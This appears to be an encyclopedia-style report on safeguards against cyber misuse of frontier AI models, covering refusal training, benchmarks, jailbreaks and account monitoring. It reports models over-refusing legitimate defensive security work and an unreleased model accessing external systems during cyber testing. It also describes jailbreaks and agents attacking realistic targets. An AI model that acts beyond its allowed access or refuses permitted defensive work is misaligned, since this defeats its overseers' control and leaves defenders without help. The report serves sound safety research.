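# Technical safeguards against the cyber misuse of frontier AI models

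## What counts as a safeguard against cyber misuse

Technical misuse safeguards are measures that stop people from getting an artificial intelligence (AI) model's help with harmful cyberattacks. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, train some of these safeguards into the model and build others into the software that carries requests in and answers out. Companies that offer someone else's model in their own products can add more. Examples include training the model to refuse to write ransomware, automatically filtering requests and answers, and checking users' identities. Industry documents usually treat encryption of the model's files, which guards against theft, as a separate subject, protection of the model.

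The subject would be much simpler if attackers asked for different things than defenders do. Mostly they do not.

### One request, two senders

Suppose someone asks a language model to find the flaw in a few hundred lines of server code, and it identifies a function that never checks the length of its input. The software's maintainer could use that answer to fix the flaw, but an intruder could use it to start writing an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Their requests could be identical. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) uses vulnerability identification to explain why it calls cybersecurity work with language models dual use. The Forum is the industry body in which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI work together on severe risks. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners early access to its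 Claude Mythos Preview model so that they could find vulnerabilities before attackers did, as PYMNTS's *IAPS Recommends Federal Action to Secure Frontier AI Models From Theft* reports.

A model can help at any stage of a cyberattack. The attacker first gathers information about the target (reconnaissance), then gets in, perhaps through a deceptive email or a software flaw. Once inside, the attacker runs code, gains higher privileges, moves to other machines and stays hidden long enough to copy data out or encrypt it for ransom. This sequence is usually called the kill chain. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to map it explicitly, using established schemes such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and then to look for bottlenecks, the steps that hold most attackers up. Safeguards should go where a model would remove a bottleneck. The help a model adds there,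 beyond what search engines and existing tools already provide, is called uplift.

Some steps in the chain have more legitimate uses than others. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, routinely scan networks and probe for weak spots, but hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to request a program that encrypts a stranger's files and hides from antivirus software. Requests to find a flaw are mostly legitimate. Requests for a working exploit are more ambiguous, since defenders also write exploits to prove that a flaw is real. The difference between a maintainer's request and an intruder's is mostly context. According to the Forum, effective screening often has to consider who is asking, what kind of target is involved and whether the help would remove a critical bottleneck. A block of code alone provides little of this information, so any safeguard at this point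 in the chain will sometimes turn away maintainers and sometimes help intruders.

### The definition, and what it leaves out

The Forum's cyber report, dated 13 February 2026, defines technical misuse safeguards as technical interventions that developers and deployers use to keep users from "eliciting information, actions, or assistance" that would serve a harmful cyberattack. The definition includes "actions" because current AI agents, which are models that run commands and use tools over many steps, could carry out part of an attack without explaining it to anyone. The word "users" limits the definition to people who access the model through normal channels and ask it for something.

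Most of the definition's wording comes from earlier documents. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, defined misuse safeguards in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* as technical interventions by frontier AI developers that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. The institute's accompanying post, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, gives an example in which a developer turns a usage policy rule against malicious cyberattacks into a requirement that safeguards prevent users from carrying them out. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) adopted this definition, crediting it in a footnote, and widened it to cover "assistance" and to include downstream developers, who build on models trained by others. The cyber report added deployers and replaced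 "harmful use cases" with cyberattacks.

Including deployers matters because a developer's safeguards may not all reach users when a deployer offers the model in its own product or platform. A safeguard trained into the model stays with it, but a filter that runs on the developer's own chat service may not carry over. In comments to the American AI Safety Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) warned that a developer's risk assessments and guardrails may not always apply to downstream applications, and said that developers should tell deployers how uncertain it is that they will apply. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) adds that classifiers and user monitoring may be useful to downstream developers who configure their own deployments.

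The Frontier Model Forum's cyber report excludes safeguards that protect the models themselves from compromise, such as jailbreak prevention and secure access protocols. The Forum's biological brief of July 2025 had a slightly broader exclusion, for measures that protect "the safeguards or models themselves". This looks more like a division of labour than a theory of what counts as a safeguard. The Forum's *Publications* include a July 2024 brief on foundational security practices and another, published ten days after the cyber report, on adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a copycat model on another model's outputs. The contents page of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows a similar division, with safety mitigations under systemic risk and a separate chapter on security risk management.

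### Where a measure applies and what it does

The Forum sorts safeguards along two dimensions, one of which is where the measure applies. Model-level measures change the model's parameters during training, so that the model behaves differently wherever it runs. System-level measures monitor, filter or restrict the model's inputs and outputs without changing its parameters. Societal measures, such as regulation or coordination between organisations, operate outside the model and its immediate surroundings.

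The other dimension is function, and here the Forum has five categories.

Capability limitation aims to keep dangerous knowledge or skills out of the model. A developer might remove them after training (unlearning) or train the model on plausible falsehoods about the subject. The Frontier Model Forum says that, for cyber, these methods are largely experimental and not widely used. The reason is again dual use, since maintainers also need models that can find flaws in code. *Frontier Mitigations* notes that some of the cybersecurity knowledge that lets models help defend systems could also help attackers, and that removing all such knowledge would severely degrade the model for legitimate work.

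Behavioural alignment changes how a model responds without removing its cyber capabilities. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers, then refine its behaviour with feedback from people or other AI systems. The model may then refuse outright or give what OpenAI calls a safe completion, which helps with the educational part of a dual-use question but withholds operational detail.

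Detection and intervention covers automated systems, mainly classifiers, that check requests and answers for signs of misuse, and the monitoring of accounts over longer periods. A series of increasingly specific questions about exploit techniques within an hour may be a sign of misuse, even though a single such question may be harmless.

Access control governs who may use a model, which capabilities they get and how the model may interact with outside systems. A developer might release a model to vetted security professionals first and to everyone else later.

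Finally, ecosystem measures strengthen other people's defences. Developers share information about misuse with governments and each other, and support tools that find and patch vulnerabilities.

The two dimensions overlap more than the layout suggests. Capability limitation and behavioural alignment are model-level almost by definition, detection and access control are system-level, and the ecosystem measures are mostly societal. The Forum's table of ecosystem measures includes one misfit, programmes that give vetted defenders wider access to a model's cyber abilities. These programmes change who may use which capability, which is how the same report defines access control. *Frontier Mitigations* had listed user verification and tiered access under access control, which seems the more natural place for these programmes.

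The cyber report took its scheme from two earlier reports. *Frontier Mitigations*, from 30 June 2025, set out the five functions for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI systems acting autonomously, and concentrated on the model and system levels. A month later the biological brief added the three places of application, including society, and illustrated the scheme with examples about pathogens. Some of what applied in biology did not carry over to cyber. In biology, the Frontier Model Forum found that capability limitation was common for language models. There was also a physical chokepoint, because whoever designs a dangerous genetic sequence still needs somebody to make the DNA, and synthesis companies can screen the order. The cyber report has no counterpart to this chokepoint, since an exploit is complete as text. Safeguards on the model and its traffic therefore have to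 do more, in a field where it is harder to tell good requests from bad.

### Five cases

The table applies the scheme to five measures. The last column follows the Forum's exclusion to the letter.

| Measure | Where it applies | What it does | Which side of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses to write ransomware | Model | Shapes behaviour | Misuse safeguard |
| A classifier screens requests and answers | System | Detects and intervenes | Misuse safeguard |
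| The provider checks a user's identity before allowing sensitive work | System | Controls access | Misuse safeguard |
| The developer encrypts the stored weights | Developer's infrastructure | Prevents theft | Protection of the model |
| Vetted users must log in with strong authentication | System | Keeps intruders out of accounts | Protection of the model |

Refusals and classifiers clearly count as safeguards against misuse, because both can keep a user from getting a harmful answer. Encrypting the model's weights seems at first not to count, since a user of a chat service never has access to them. Identity checks and login rules are harder to separate. They may appear on the same screen, and a vetted penetration tester would probably think of them as one procedure.

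### Where the line gives way

A jailbreak is a way of prompting or steering a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most or all harmful tasks of a given kind. A jailbreak through a prompt defeats a misuse safeguard, either the refusal or the filter, but leaves the model's weights and the system unchanged for the next user. The Forum nevertheless classes the prevention of jailbreaks as protection of the model.

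Jailbreaks are not specific to cyber, and a defence against them would work equally well against requests about pathogens, so the Forum could reasonably prefer to cover them once, outside its report on cyber risk. But its documents on both risks discuss them. The biological brief lists adversarial training, in which the model learns from inputs designed to deceive it, as a form of refusal training, and names real-world jailbreaks as a source of training material. The cyber report advises evaluators to test safeguards in combination with jailbreaks, and it lists mechanisms that resist jailbreaking among continuing work on mitigations. The AI Security Institute leaves out only the security measures that prevent model theft, and it cites new jailbreaks as a reason for developers to reassess their safeguards regularly.

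It seems best to judge the strength of a misuse safeguard partly by how well it resists jailbreaks. A filter that blocks every plain request for exploit code but allows the same request once a user finds a working jailbreak is a weak safeguard. Calling it a strong safeguard with a separate security problem would make the published results look better than they are.

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, can run the model privately with enough computing power. No system-level safeguard then applies, because the thief's copy has no classifier in front of it and no account to ban. The model's refusals remain, but they are a weak obstacle. Safety training, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes, changes surface behaviour and leaves the underlying capability intact, and further training can undo it. Capability limitation would survive theft best, but it is hardly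 used for cyber, and the Forum warns that even unlearning may be reversible with modest effort.

All the system-level safeguards depend on the security of the weights, though that security is not itself a misuse safeguard. The biological brief explicitly covers only "legitimately accessed" systems. In a memo of 14 May 2026, Joe O'Brien, Brianna Rosen and Christopher Covino of IAPS, an AI policy institute, called for a response that would secure frontier models against adversaries as well as strengthen defence, PYMNTS reported. Publishing weights openly has much the same effect as having them stolen, because anyone can then run the model outside the developer's systems, and any remaining protection has to come from the model's training or from society at large.

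Access control, which decides who may use a capability, can depend on secure access, which keeps out people who were never admitted. Suppose a developer checks a penetration tester's credentials and then relaxes the cyber limits on her account. The check is a misuse safeguard, but under the Forum's wording, the rule that she must log in with a hardware key counts as protection of the model. If a criminal takes over her account, he also gets the relaxed limits, and the check has achieved nothing. The login rule is therefore part of what makes the identity check work for vetted users, and it matters more as their access widens. The AI Security Institute's terms suit this case better. System safeguards stop people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the model, and access safeguards, such as the hardware key, stop dangerous people from getting access at all.

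The last hard case is a measure that restrains a model when nobody has asked it to attack anything. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for stronger monitoring, alignment and containment safeguards at all stages of training, after an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes an unreleased model that had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. Sandboxing, which confines a model to a closed computing environment, can address this risk. The Forum mentions fully automated attacks among the dangers its mitigations address, and *Frontier Mitigations* classes sandboxing as access control. But the definition of a technical misuse safeguard refers only to users, so strictly it excludes containment of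 a model that acts on its own, even where the same monitoring software serves both purposes.

### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

Developers tie the strength of a model's safeguards to what the model can do. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes an approach in which a company specifies risk thresholds in advance, commits to particular mitigations at each one, and is prepared to pause if the mitigations are not in place. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first policies of this kind, now usually called frontier AI frameworks, in late 2023.

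The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes two tests. The first is whether a model has crossed an enabling capability threshold, meaning it has an ability that could permit extreme harm if the developer released it without further safeguards. If it has, the developer must then judge whether the model with its safeguards is acceptable for release or further training. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software might therefore still be released, provided the developer is satisfied that refusals, filters and access limits keep the remaining risk acceptably low.

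The cyber report compares the members' thresholds as of January 2026. In the table below, a zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about.

| Developer | Cyber threshold, in brief |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Material uplift that lets a moderately skilled person discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Significant enhancement or automation of sophisticated destructive attacks, for example through new zero-day exploit chains |
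| Google DeepMind | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Meta | Automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network; automated exploitation of critical zero-days before defenders patch them; widespread economic damage through scaled fraud |
| Microsoft | Four levels, from Low to Critical; at High, meaningful uplift to a low-to-medium skilled person for highly disruptive attacks |
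| OpenAI | Two levels, High and Critical |

Two concerns recur in these wordings, that a model could make an amateur dangerous and that it could carry out an entire attack without a human. Amazon specifies an attacker with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber work, while Google DeepMind's entry names no attacker or technique. Meta's entry is based on real-world outcomes and is the only one in the table that includes fraud. No developer defines how much uplift is "significant" or "material", and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this leaves the decision to each developer. The Forum also notes that the frameworks generally contain little about highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, who may be capable of the greatest harm. Microsoft's Critical level is a partial exception because it includes an expert actor working against hardened targets.

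A developer can measure a model's risk against the tools available at a fixed date or against those available now. In June 2025, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, while Amazon, Meta and Microsoft assessed what a model added to existing tools. A fixed baseline is consistent, but it may hold back a careful developer while others continue. A baseline that moves with existing tools has a less obvious problem, which the Frontier Model Forum calls risk creep. Each new model adds too little risk over the previous one to cross the threshold, but the total risk keeps growing.

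OpenAI's two capability levels, High and Critical, come up most often in the later history of cyber safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could introduce unprecedented new ones. Under version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, a model reaches High for cyber if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, either by automating whole operations against reasonably defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally useful vulnerabilities. It reaches Critical if, with tools but without human intervention, it can develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems, or if it can devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level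 goal.

Before OpenAI deploys a model at the High level, it requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, according to its announcement, quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). There are no outside customers to refuse or vet during development, so safeguards at Critical have to include controls on OpenAI's own staff and on the model. The Forum's definition barely covers such controls.

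No single test can show whether a model has reached a level, so the decision takes judgement. One common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking puzzle in which the model must break into an isolated system and retrieve a hidden string. GPT-5 scored 27% on such an exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to OpenAI figures reported in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI said in December that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. The steep rise justifies this caution, though the scores are an imperfect guide to real attacks. The Forum points out that models may have seen published solutions in training and that the exercise gives them a clear objective, which a real intruder often lacks.

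Outside critics have found OpenAI's framework underdeveloped at the highest capability levels. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, especially for cyber, and objects that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. *Closing the AI Security Gap* criticizes frontier companies in general for being vague about the security measures they would apply to models above High or its equivalent, and OpenAI for promising additional safeguards for models in internal use only at Critical. These objections were still fairly theoretical when they were made. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model called Astra. eWeek reported that by 19 August the company was preparing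 another version of the framework.

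## From 2023: training models to decline harmful requests

Cyber safeguards began with refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's policy at the launch of GPT-4 in 2023 as effectively binary. The model had to refuse outright if a prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or looked too much like one that did. This rule works well enough for ransomware requests, but when a request could come from either a maintainer or an intruder, the developer must choose between refusing the maintainer and helping the intruder.

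### How a model learns to decline

This training usually has two stages, first examples and then feedback. The user with the flawed server code might now ask the model to find the flaw and also write a working exploit for it.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs requests like this one with answers that follow its written policy. The answer here might point to the unchecked input, show how to repair the code, and decline to write the exploit. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make that answer more likely for that request and, the developer hopes, for similar ones. Either people or a model can write the example answers. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its o1 and o3 models, the developer adds the relevant policy to each request and records the model's reasoning and answer. A second model discards unsafe answers. The developer then removes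 the policy from the requests and trains the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. In the version that relies on human preferences, the model writes several answers to the exploit request, such as a working exploit, a one-line refusal and an explanation with a patch. Human raters compare the answers, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which ones they prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model over many rounds so that its answers get higher predicted scores. If the raters prefer the patch, the model learns to offer patches, but if they approve of any refusal that sounds responsible, it learns to refuse maintainers too.

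AI feedback replaces many of these human comparisons. Another model scores the answers against a set of written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. For the exploit request, a principle might favour the answer that helps the code's owner without giving an intruder a finished tool. This method needs less human labelling, though the people writing the principles still have to decide how much help is too much.

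The model learns which requests to decline from their text, but it never gains a way to find out who owns the server code.

### CyberSecEval and the false refusal rate

Meta's CyberSecEval, released in December 2023, was one of the first systematic measurements of how often models declined to help with cyberattacks. Meta gave each model a large set of attack requests covering ten categories of tactics from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, and a second language model judged whether each answer complied. On average, the models complied with 52% of the requests.

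*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) repeated the tests in March and April 2024 and found average compliance of 28%. The paper credited the fall to safety training, since models rarely refuse technical requests without it. The set of models had also changed, with newer ones such as Llama 3 in the second round, so the two averages compare what developers offered at each date, not the same models over time. Models complied least often with requests for help evading detection or running code on a victim's machine, and most often with requests for help with reconnaissance, which has more innocent uses. The gap between these groups of requests shrank from 34 percentage points to 10.

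A model that refused everything would score perfectly on such a test. Bhatt and colleagues therefore added borderline prompts, which sound malicious but are benign, and defined the false refusal rate as the percentage of benign prompts that a model wrongly refuses as unsafe. Several models had rates below 15%. CodeLlama-70B, a model specialised for programming, had come close to the best performers on the attack requests, but it also refused 70% of the benign prompts.

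Meta's borderline prompts were synthetic. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed 2,390 real, legitimate single-turn conversations with three models from 2024. The conversations came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Overall, the models refused 12.2% of the requests, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet refusing 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. These figures count degraded help, such as answers too vague to use, as refusal. The refusal rate was highest for system hardening (closing off weak points before an attacker finds them), at 43.8%, and zero for log analysis.

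Wording made a large difference. The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the others. Students who said they were authorised, for instance by mentioning that they were on the defending team, were refused more often (21.8%) than students who did not (11.6%). When Campbell and colleagues removed the claim but kept the task, the rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest that the claim marks a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to associate it with attackers who lie. The second explanation would make the behaviour partly reasonable, since anyone can type the claim, but honest defenders are still refused more often when they explain themselves.

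The models' refusals depended on more than keywords. A classifier that used only the attack terms and authorisation claims predicted refusals little better than chance, scoring 0.572 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used a numerical representation of each prompt's overall meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have learned to refuse prompts that are close in meaning to harmful ones, including a good deal of ordinary defensive work.

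### Safe completions

OpenAI addressed this problem with GPT-5, introduced in August 2025, by training the model on the safety of its output instead of the user's apparent intent. Yuan and colleagues show why intent is a poor guide with two prompts that asked for the same technical details about igniting a firework material. The older o3 model answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious.

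Safe-completion training keeps the two stages but changes what they teach. In the supervised stage the model learns to choose between three kinds of response: a direct answer, a safe completion without the operational detail, and a refusal that offers an alternative. In the reinforcement stage each answer gets two scores between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

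In the earlier exploit example, using invented scores, a working exploit might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal 0.1 and 1, and an explanation of the flaw with a patch 0.7 and 1. The rewards are then 0, 0.1 and 0.7, so training pushes the model towards the explanation and patch. Under a plain refusal reward, the bare refusal could have scored just as well. Intermediate safety scores let the developer penalise a minor slip less than a serious one.

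OpenAI also rewrote the policy behind the safety score to focus on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, rather than whether the user wanted instructions for wrongdoing. As before, if a user openly states a harmful purpose, the model should refuse even information that it would otherwise give.

On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Those two models differ in many ways besides safety training, so a comparison of two smaller models that differed only in their safety training is better evidence. On dual-use prompts, the safe-completion model was safer than the refusal-trained one. It was about as safe on the other prompts, except that it was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Human reviewers, who did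 not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%.

It is unclear how far this carries over to cyber. The broad illicit category included cyber prompts, but the detailed case study covered biology. In that study, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Withholding detail is probably easier in biology, where a general account of a technique falls far short of a working protocol. In cyber, exact instructions that help a maintainer repair a flaw also show an intruder where it is.

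### Judging a request by its content

Safe completions still need a rule for how much help is too much. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal et al., February 2026) proposes one way to write it. The team, mostly from the AI security company Irregular, asked cybersecurity experts to label example requests by technical substance and ignore the stated purpose. The team refined the labels until it found no more obvious pairs of requests that had the same description but deserved different treatment, which left five properties.

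In their main example, a user asks an AI agent that has a company's cloud credentials to search all the company's storage for files with words like "password" or "key" in their names, copy these files elsewhere, and erase the past day's audit logs. The table gives the experts' ratings.

| Property | What it estimates | Rating of this request |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack's work the model would do | Meaningful: the model carries out core steps of the theft |
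| Offensive risk | The harm if the user means to attack | Medium: stolen credentials can open further systems |
| Technical complexity | The expertise that the answer demonstrates | Low to moderate: roughly one to three years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Limited: useful in rare audits or incident response |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders ask for this | Low: routine work seldom combines these steps |

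An organisation has to choose a policy that turns the ratings into a decision, and Linder and colleagues deliberately recommend none. Their strictest example policy allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. It would refuse this request, along with many useful ones, as they admit.

Contribution is the property most relevant to the server code. Checking code for unused imports contributes nothing to an attack, and checking it for common vulnerabilities contributes a little. Writing an exploit as well counts as a meaningful contribution, and finding targets online and running the exploit against them counts as full or nearly full automation. A developer could set its threshold for refusal between any two of these steps. The other properties help distinguish requests that the standard catalogues group together. In MITRE ATT&CK, a request to make a script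 start automatically on Windows falls under the same technique as a similar request about a Cisco network device. The experts rated the Windows request as lower in risk, simpler and far more common among legitimate users.

Linder and colleagues also tried two versions of the cloud request, differing only in the preamble, on three frontier models. All three refused one version and complied with the other. Linder and colleagues consider this an inconsistency and would remove it by having models ignore stated intent altogether. OpenAI's policy, by contrast, is to refuse anyone who announces a harmful purpose, and on this narrow point OpenAI seems to have the better case. Few people gain by falsely claiming to be criminals, so an admission is worth believing. An innocent explanation, or none at all, is much weaker evidence of intent, so the models' compliance with the other version is the troubling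 part of the result.

The framework needs a system that can assign the labels automatically, which Linder and colleagues leave others to build. Experts sometimes disagreed about how much skill a task required. Linder and colleagues also call the ratings of expected frequency highly subjective and would prefer to base them on usage data. The framework judges each request separately, so it can miss an attack spread over many requests.

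### What newer tests found

*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) explains why comparing the results of successive tests to find a trend would be misleading. It reviews thirteen public sets of prompts for testing whether models refuse to write malicious code. The sets range from 100 to 12,662 prompts, classify malware differently and use different judges. None reports a standard statistic for agreement between judges on what counts as a refusal. Results also depend on the mix of prompts. In an unpublished test of thirteen coding models, Young and Moody found that the models nearly always refused to explain a harmful topic but were less likely to refuse to write the corresponding program. The difference in refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points, depending on the model.

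With that caution, the most recent results look different from Meta's. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, on 150 real questions from a public security forum. Three experts had sorted the questions into benign, ambiguous and high-risk groups of fifty. The 400 results for the ambiguous questions were 9 refusals, 76 limited answers, 301 full answers (75.3%) and 14 blocks by the provider's own systems before the model answered. Eight of the nine refusals came from one model, MiniMax M2.5. GPT-5.6 Sol never refused an ambiguous question, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed the ten answers it limited and the ten questions its provider blocked.

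In a subset with 25 questions from each group, the models fully answered 199 of 200 benign requests and 102 of 200 high-risk ones. Models now seem to answer clearly benign questions, at least when experts have picked them for clarity. Fully answering half the high-risk requests is harder to defend, although the questions were already public and nobody checked whether the answers would work in an attack. GPT-5.6 Sol scored most of the answers, including its own, but the three experts confirmed its labels on a sample of 200.

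Agents, which act on a target instead of describing what to do, are a harder test of refusal training. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian et al., 2026) tested eight models on twenty web-hacking tasks, five times each. In the simplest version, the target was a harmless dummy page with a real site's address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused every time. In a more realistic version, the vulnerable pages sat within actual government, healthcare, power or transport websites. Six of the eight models then refused 5% of the time or less, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never refused. GPT-5.2 refused most often, at 62%. Agents examined the target, recognised that it was real and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs.

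Jones and colleagues conclude that the refusals depended on the wording of the request and hardly at all on what the agent was attacking. They propose that agents inspect a target before deciding, always refuse to attack those four kinds of infrastructure, and always help with practice targets. Everything else would depend on context, which they say covers most cybersecurity work. The proposal therefore settles the easy cases but does little to resolve cases like the maintainer's exploit.

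### Removing the capability

If a model cannot reliably identify which users to refuse, its developer might prefer that it lacked the dangerous ability altogether. Unlearning tries to remove that ability from a trained model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) offered a way to measure this. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry (*Exploration Hacking*, 2026). The paper also introduced RMU, an unlearning method that lowers a model's score on these questions while preserving its general performance.

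In cybersecurity, a lower score on a test of this kind is limited evidence that a model is less able to help with an attack. Bhatt and colleagues distinguish such tests, which measure a model's knowledge of security, from tests of what it can do. A model could fail to recall the names of attack techniques and still find the unchecked input in server code.

Filtering the training data has a similar weakness. A developer can remove published exploits and malware before training, but not programming material in general. In the exploitation tests of *CyberSecEval 2*, models with stronger general coding ability did better, which suggests that much of the skill comes from learning to code well. An agent with web access could also look up some of the removed material. Stronger adjustments to training would reduce the coding ability that customers pay for, which helps explain why such methods remain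 experimental against cyber misuse.

### What training leaves open

Refusal training leaves a model's abilities in place, so its effect can vary with the conversation. When Yang and colleagues put different conversations before the same ambiguous questions, the rate of full compliance ranged from 57.8% to 81.0%.

Attackers can also fine-tune away a model's refusals if they have its weights, or choose a model that rarely refuses. Campbell and colleagues point out that refusals therefore burden defenders more than attackers, because defenders inside organisations generally have to use the safety-trained product unmodified.

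Better training would still not let a model verify who is asking. When Jones and colleagues, posing as a Wikipedia security engineer, asked Claude Code to test a login page, it refused and explained that it could not verify their authorisation. It was right to refuse an impostor, but it would have refused a real engineer too. Claude Opus 4.5 helped with similar tasks and, when questioned afterwards, asked to see proof of authorisation, but a document pasted into a conversation is easy to forge. Reliable proof has to come from outside the conversation, and in 2026 developers began to arrange this by checking defenders' identities before giving them wider access.

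## From 2024: monitoring accounts and banning attackers

Providers monitor what an account does over hours, days or weeks, and ban it if the pattern suggests an attacker. Refusal training, by contrast, acts within a single conversation. Much of the monitoring happens after the model has answered, so it cannot undo help already given, but investigators can draw on far more evidence than one request contains.

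A case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) shows why the extra evidence matters. ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking user's request for malware but did provide smaller pieces of code, including code to read passwords saved in a browser, monitor the clipboard and send files to a chat on the messaging app Telegram. A password manager might need the first, a clipboard history tool the second and a backup script the third. Someone who wants all three, and keeps refining them across conversations and accounts, is more likely to be building a program that steals passwords. OpenAI also found posts about this work in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminals, which no check on a single request could have revealed.

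### From stored conversations to a ban

The provider keeps conversations for a time, along with account details such as email addresses. Automated systems score the activity for signs of misuse, and human investigators examine suspicious accounts and look for others run by the same people. In one of OpenAI's cases, phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening malware, had reportedly also come from the email address behind a ChatGPT account. Investigators ban all the linked accounts and adjust the automated systems to recognise similar behaviour. They also send partners indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and domain names that help others recognise the same attacker.

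*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how Anthropic scored 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. An account could get up to 35 points for the threat its user posed (intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection), 35 for the help the model could give through the interface used, and 30 for actual or possible damage. The number of attack techniques correlated only weakly with the total score (0.27). The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a network, averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. A system that only counted suspicious requests would therefore rank some of the most dangerous users too low.

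The Frontier Model Forum lists two weaknesses of abuse monitoring. Manual review is slow and hard to scale, and abusive patterns are hard to define without invading users' privacy or flagging harmless research. A security researcher who spends an afternoon on one class of exploit may look much like an attacker. A mistaken ban also does more harm than a mistaken refusal, because the user loses access to the whole service.

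### What the developers reported

OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024 and had described more than 40 networks by October 2025. Many of these networks ran scams or influence operations, which use covert propaganda to sway public opinion. The cyber cases from October 2025 involved Russian-, Korean- and Chinese-language users who wanted phishing emails and help with malware. According to OpenAI, its models consistently refused outright malicious requests and gave these users no new offensive capabilities. The refusals seem to have worked as designed, but the users still got some useful help, mostly through dual-use requests, which OpenAI calls the gray zone.

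Some users keep using a model after it refuses a request, which can help investigators. Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026) describes a case that OpenAI published in February 2026. ChatGPT refused to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user came back to have it polish status reports on the same campaign. Internal reports also exposed a Russian influence operation in Latin America that OpenAI disclosed on 8 October 2026. Its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write these reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

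Google's reports describe a steeper change. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, wrote that until January 2025 attackers used Google's Gemini models mostly to save time. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described malware in active use that relied on AI to change its behaviour while running. In May 2026, Google announced the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker had planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented this. Google can also see attacks from the victims' side through the work of Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for its clients. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on that work as well as on activity in Gemini.

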